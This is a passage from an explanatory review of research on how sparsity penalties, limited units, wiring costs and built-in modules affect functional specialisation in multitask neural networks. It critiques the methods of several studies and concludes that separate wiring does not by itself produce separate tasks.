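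Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested penalties like these in a feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. The network received two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b, and had to compute five things at once:

a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b)

Each of these five rules had its own output units, but all shared the hidden layers. After training, the researchers removed one weight at a time and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they selected about a quarter of the weights in each layer, choosing those whose removal changed the output most (fewer if many had no effect).

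They then scored how specialised the selected weights were. If p_r is the share of a weight's effect that falls on rule r, its score is

(Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that affects only one rule scores 1, one that affects two rules equally scores 0.375, and one that affects all five equally scores 0. The layer's score, M, is an average over its weights that counts weights with larger effects more heavily.

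Without a penalty, the median M over 30 networks was 0.278 for the weights of the first hidden layer, 0.375 for the second and 0.277 for the third. An L1 penalty of strength 1 raised the third layer's score to 0.481, and a strength of 5 raised it to 0.883. Doubling the strength to 10 left it about the same, at 0.874. The second layer's score reached intermediate values and then levelled off. Even under a penalty that made the third layer highly specialised, the first layer stayed fairly unspecialised, and its weights still served several rules.

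Specialisation also took time to develop. At strength 5, M in the third layer was 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the training data and reached 0.883 only after 5,000.

Shi and colleagues suggest that later layers are easier to divide because earlier ones have already transformed the inputs into features that separate the rules. A simpler explanation is that the high M may mainly reflect how the units of the last hidden layer are divided among the rules. A weight in the third layer can affect the answers only through the one unit it feeds, so if the penalty leaves that unit connected to a single rule's outputs, all of the unit's incoming weights will score 1. This is real specialisation, but it happens one step before the outputs, which were separate from the start.

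An L2 penalty gave larger sets of important weights than an L1 penalty of the same strength, and a lower M in the later layers. L2 pushes less on a weight as it shrinks, so it makes many weights small without removing them, whereas L1 keeps pushing until the weight is zero.

### Do the selected weights work on their own?

Shi and colleagues also kept only the weights selected for one rule and set the others to zero. With a penalty, the remaining network performed that rule nearly as well as the full network, so a small set of weights is enough for each rule. Its accuracy on the other rules fell. At penalty strength 5, the sets were much smaller than without a penalty but still worked.

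The fall on the other rules is weaker evidence, because the design seems to guarantee it. A weight that feeds the outputs for ab can't affect the answer to a + b, so it never counts as important for a + b. Keeping only the weights that are important for a + b therefore disconnects the outputs for ab, even if the hidden layers compute both rules with the same units. A fairer test would keep all the output weights and remove weights only from the hidden layers. M doesn't have this problem, since it measures the effect of each hidden weight on all the rules.

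The same method gave similar results for logical rules, for arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits and in a small transformer. But these tasks also had separate outputs, and the researchers acknowledge that they specified the rules and their boundaries in advance.

They also rebuilt a(a + b) by using the addition weights to compute a + b, then giving the result and the original a to the multiplication weights. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, the final answer was at least as good as the full network's own. This shows that the extracted parts still compute accurately, but it is weaker evidence that they were separate inside the original network. One could also rebuild a(a + b) by running the *whole* network twice, reading off a + b the first time and the product the second time.

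Whether tasks compete for weights seems to depend on which computations they share. When the researchers counted errors on ab five times as heavily in training, the sets of weights for all five rules tended to grow, and accuracy improved on every rule. The same happened with a(a + b). Counting errors on a² or b² more heavily improved accuracy on that rule but lowered the average accuracy on the others.

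### Scarce units and growing connections

Another way to limit a network is to give it few units. In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained recurrent networks of different sizes on up to 20 tasks and calculated modularity (Q) from their recurrent weights. Q rose with the number of tasks in networks with 25 or 16 units, but had no apparent relation to it in networks with 64 or 32.

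This could explain why size seemed to matter in Sikarwar and Zhang's experiment but not in the 20-task one. Size may make a difference only when units are very scarce. But the two smallest networks also had trouble learning their tasks, and Wu and Gu report only how the weights cluster, not what the clusters do.

Wu and Gu also compared two kinds of 84-unit networks. Some had 800 recurrent connections from the start, and others started with none and gained ten at a time during training until they had 800. The networks that grew had a higher Q, whether the new connections were random, mostly short or a mixture of the two. Adding connections gradually can therefore change how they end up arranged, even when the final number is the same.

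According to Shi and colleagues, a later paper by Wu and colleagues, *Task-structured modularity emerges in artificial networks and aligns with brain architecture* (2026), connects modularity in multi-task recurrent networks to the tasks, the network's capacity and the growth of its connections. Shi and colleagues add that reusing a learned modular pattern of connections helped networks learn even after their weights were reset, especially when capacity was limited. The pattern is therefore useful in itself, but it doesn't have to give each task its own module.

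### Making long connections expensive

Brains have limited space and long connections use more resources, which may be why cells with similar functions are often close together. An ordinary artificial layer has no such constraints. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) points out that swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes neither the network's error nor the usual penalties.

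They therefore gave every unit a position and made long connections more expensive. In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues applied this to the 20 tasks, using 400 recurrent units on a square grid. The penalty was

λ (Σ |w| + A Σ d|w|)

The first sum covers all the weights and constants, and the second covers the recurrent weights, each multiplied by its length d. During training, the algorithm also swapped the positions of units whenever this reduced the loss, because gradual changes to the weights can't easily move a unit across the grid.

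About 100 units remained important after training. The researchers clustered them by task variance and found that units in the same cluster tended to be neighbours. The layout was far more orderly than 10,000 random rearrangements of the same units, both in the share of units with no neighbour from their own cluster and in how far each cluster spread.

Networks trained with an ordinary L1 penalty, or with none, were no more orderly than the random rearrangements. This was bound to happen, because the positions of the units did not affect training. Those networks could still have had functional groups, but nothing in training would have placed the units of each group together.

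A wiring cost can therefore turn functional groups into visible regions. It probably works because units with similar roles also tend to need connections to each other, so placing them together shortens the wiring. But the 20 tasks are not a very demanding test of this. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work showing that a network can solve them even when each recurrent unit is connected only to itself. Units in such a network could form functional groups without any connections between their members.

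For this reason, the researchers also used 84 harder tasks that require connections between units. The clusters again occupied their own regions. Accuracy for a given amount of wiring was about the same as with an L1 penalty, although it had been better in the 20-task network on the square grid. The researchers did not remove clusters to see which tasks the network would do worse on, so the experiment shows where units with similar responses end up, but not whether the regions work separately.

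### Two modules that share too much

The experiments so far let modules form during training. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman built the modules in advance. They connected two recurrent modules of 25 units and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The digit the network had to report depended on whether the two digits had the same parity.

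This task suits separate modules very well, because each can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. If structural modularity (dense wiring within modules and sparse wiring between them) were enough to produce functional modularity, it should do so here.

The researchers varied p, the share of possible connections between the modules that were present. For two modules with complete internal wiring, the modularity score is

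Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

They measured specialisation in three ways: how well each digit could be read from each module, how much accuracy depended on each module, and how much a module's activity changed when only one digit changed. Even with Q above 0.4, a level researchers usually consider very modular, specialisation was weak by all three measures. It rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

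The table suggests that this is because Q measures how the connections are distributed, while specialisation here depends on how much information can pass between the modules. A Q of 0.4 still leaves 69 connections in each direction, far more than the task needs, even though it seems close to the maximum. Cutting them to one hardly changes Q but severely limits what the modules can exchange.

Several other conditions made a difference:

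- **Inputs.** When both modules saw both digits, specialisation was much weaker. It then depended mainly on size, and appeared when a single module was too small to recognise both digits.
- **Outputs.** Modules specialised more when they shared one set of output units. With separate outputs, one module often made all the decisions and so had to know both digits.
- **Correlation.** When the two digits were often the same, the modules specialised less.

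The effect of correlation seems to conflict with Dorrell and colleagues' finding that correlated variables can still have separate units if every combination occurs. But part of the effect may come from the measurement. If the digits usually match, the other digit can be predicted from a module that encodes only its own, so the module will look less specialised. Dorrell and colleagues avoided this by measuring what information a unit carries about one variable when the others are already known.

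Specialisation also changed within a single trial. With many connections, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the images were noisy, it kept falling, since each new time step brought more information worth sharing. If only one digit had appeared, both modules came to represent it, and the second module later switched to representing its own. So what a module does can change from moment to moment, even when the wiring is fixed.

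### More separate wiring, but no more task specialisation

The two modules in that experiment were part of the design. One could instead train an ordinary network to form clusters in its connections. Filan and colleagues made classifiers more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, either by adding a penalty to training or by starting from weights that already formed clusters.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues then asked whether such clusters take on different tasks. They found that the clusters in ordinary trained models are highly entangled, so they added a "clusterability loss" to encourage clusters that don't interact. They studied image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR, small transformers that did modular addition, and the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma.

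The resulting models had smaller circuits, meaning that each computation involved fewer parts of the network, but they did not show more task specialisation. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that separating the wiring also separates the tasks, especially since it covers several kinds of model.

The two results are compatible. Suppose units 1 and 2 form one cluster and units 3 and 4 form another, with no connections between them, but task A needs units 1 and 3 while task B needs units 2 and 4. Removing either cluster then damages both tasks, even though the clusters are completely separate. A penalty on connections between clusters can't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on which tasks the clusters serve.

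Task-specific function can also arise without separable wiring. In the 20-task networks, removing certain groups of units harms performance on particular kinds of task, although ordinary training does nothing to place those groups together or isolate their connections. Researchers therefore have to measure both wiring and function.
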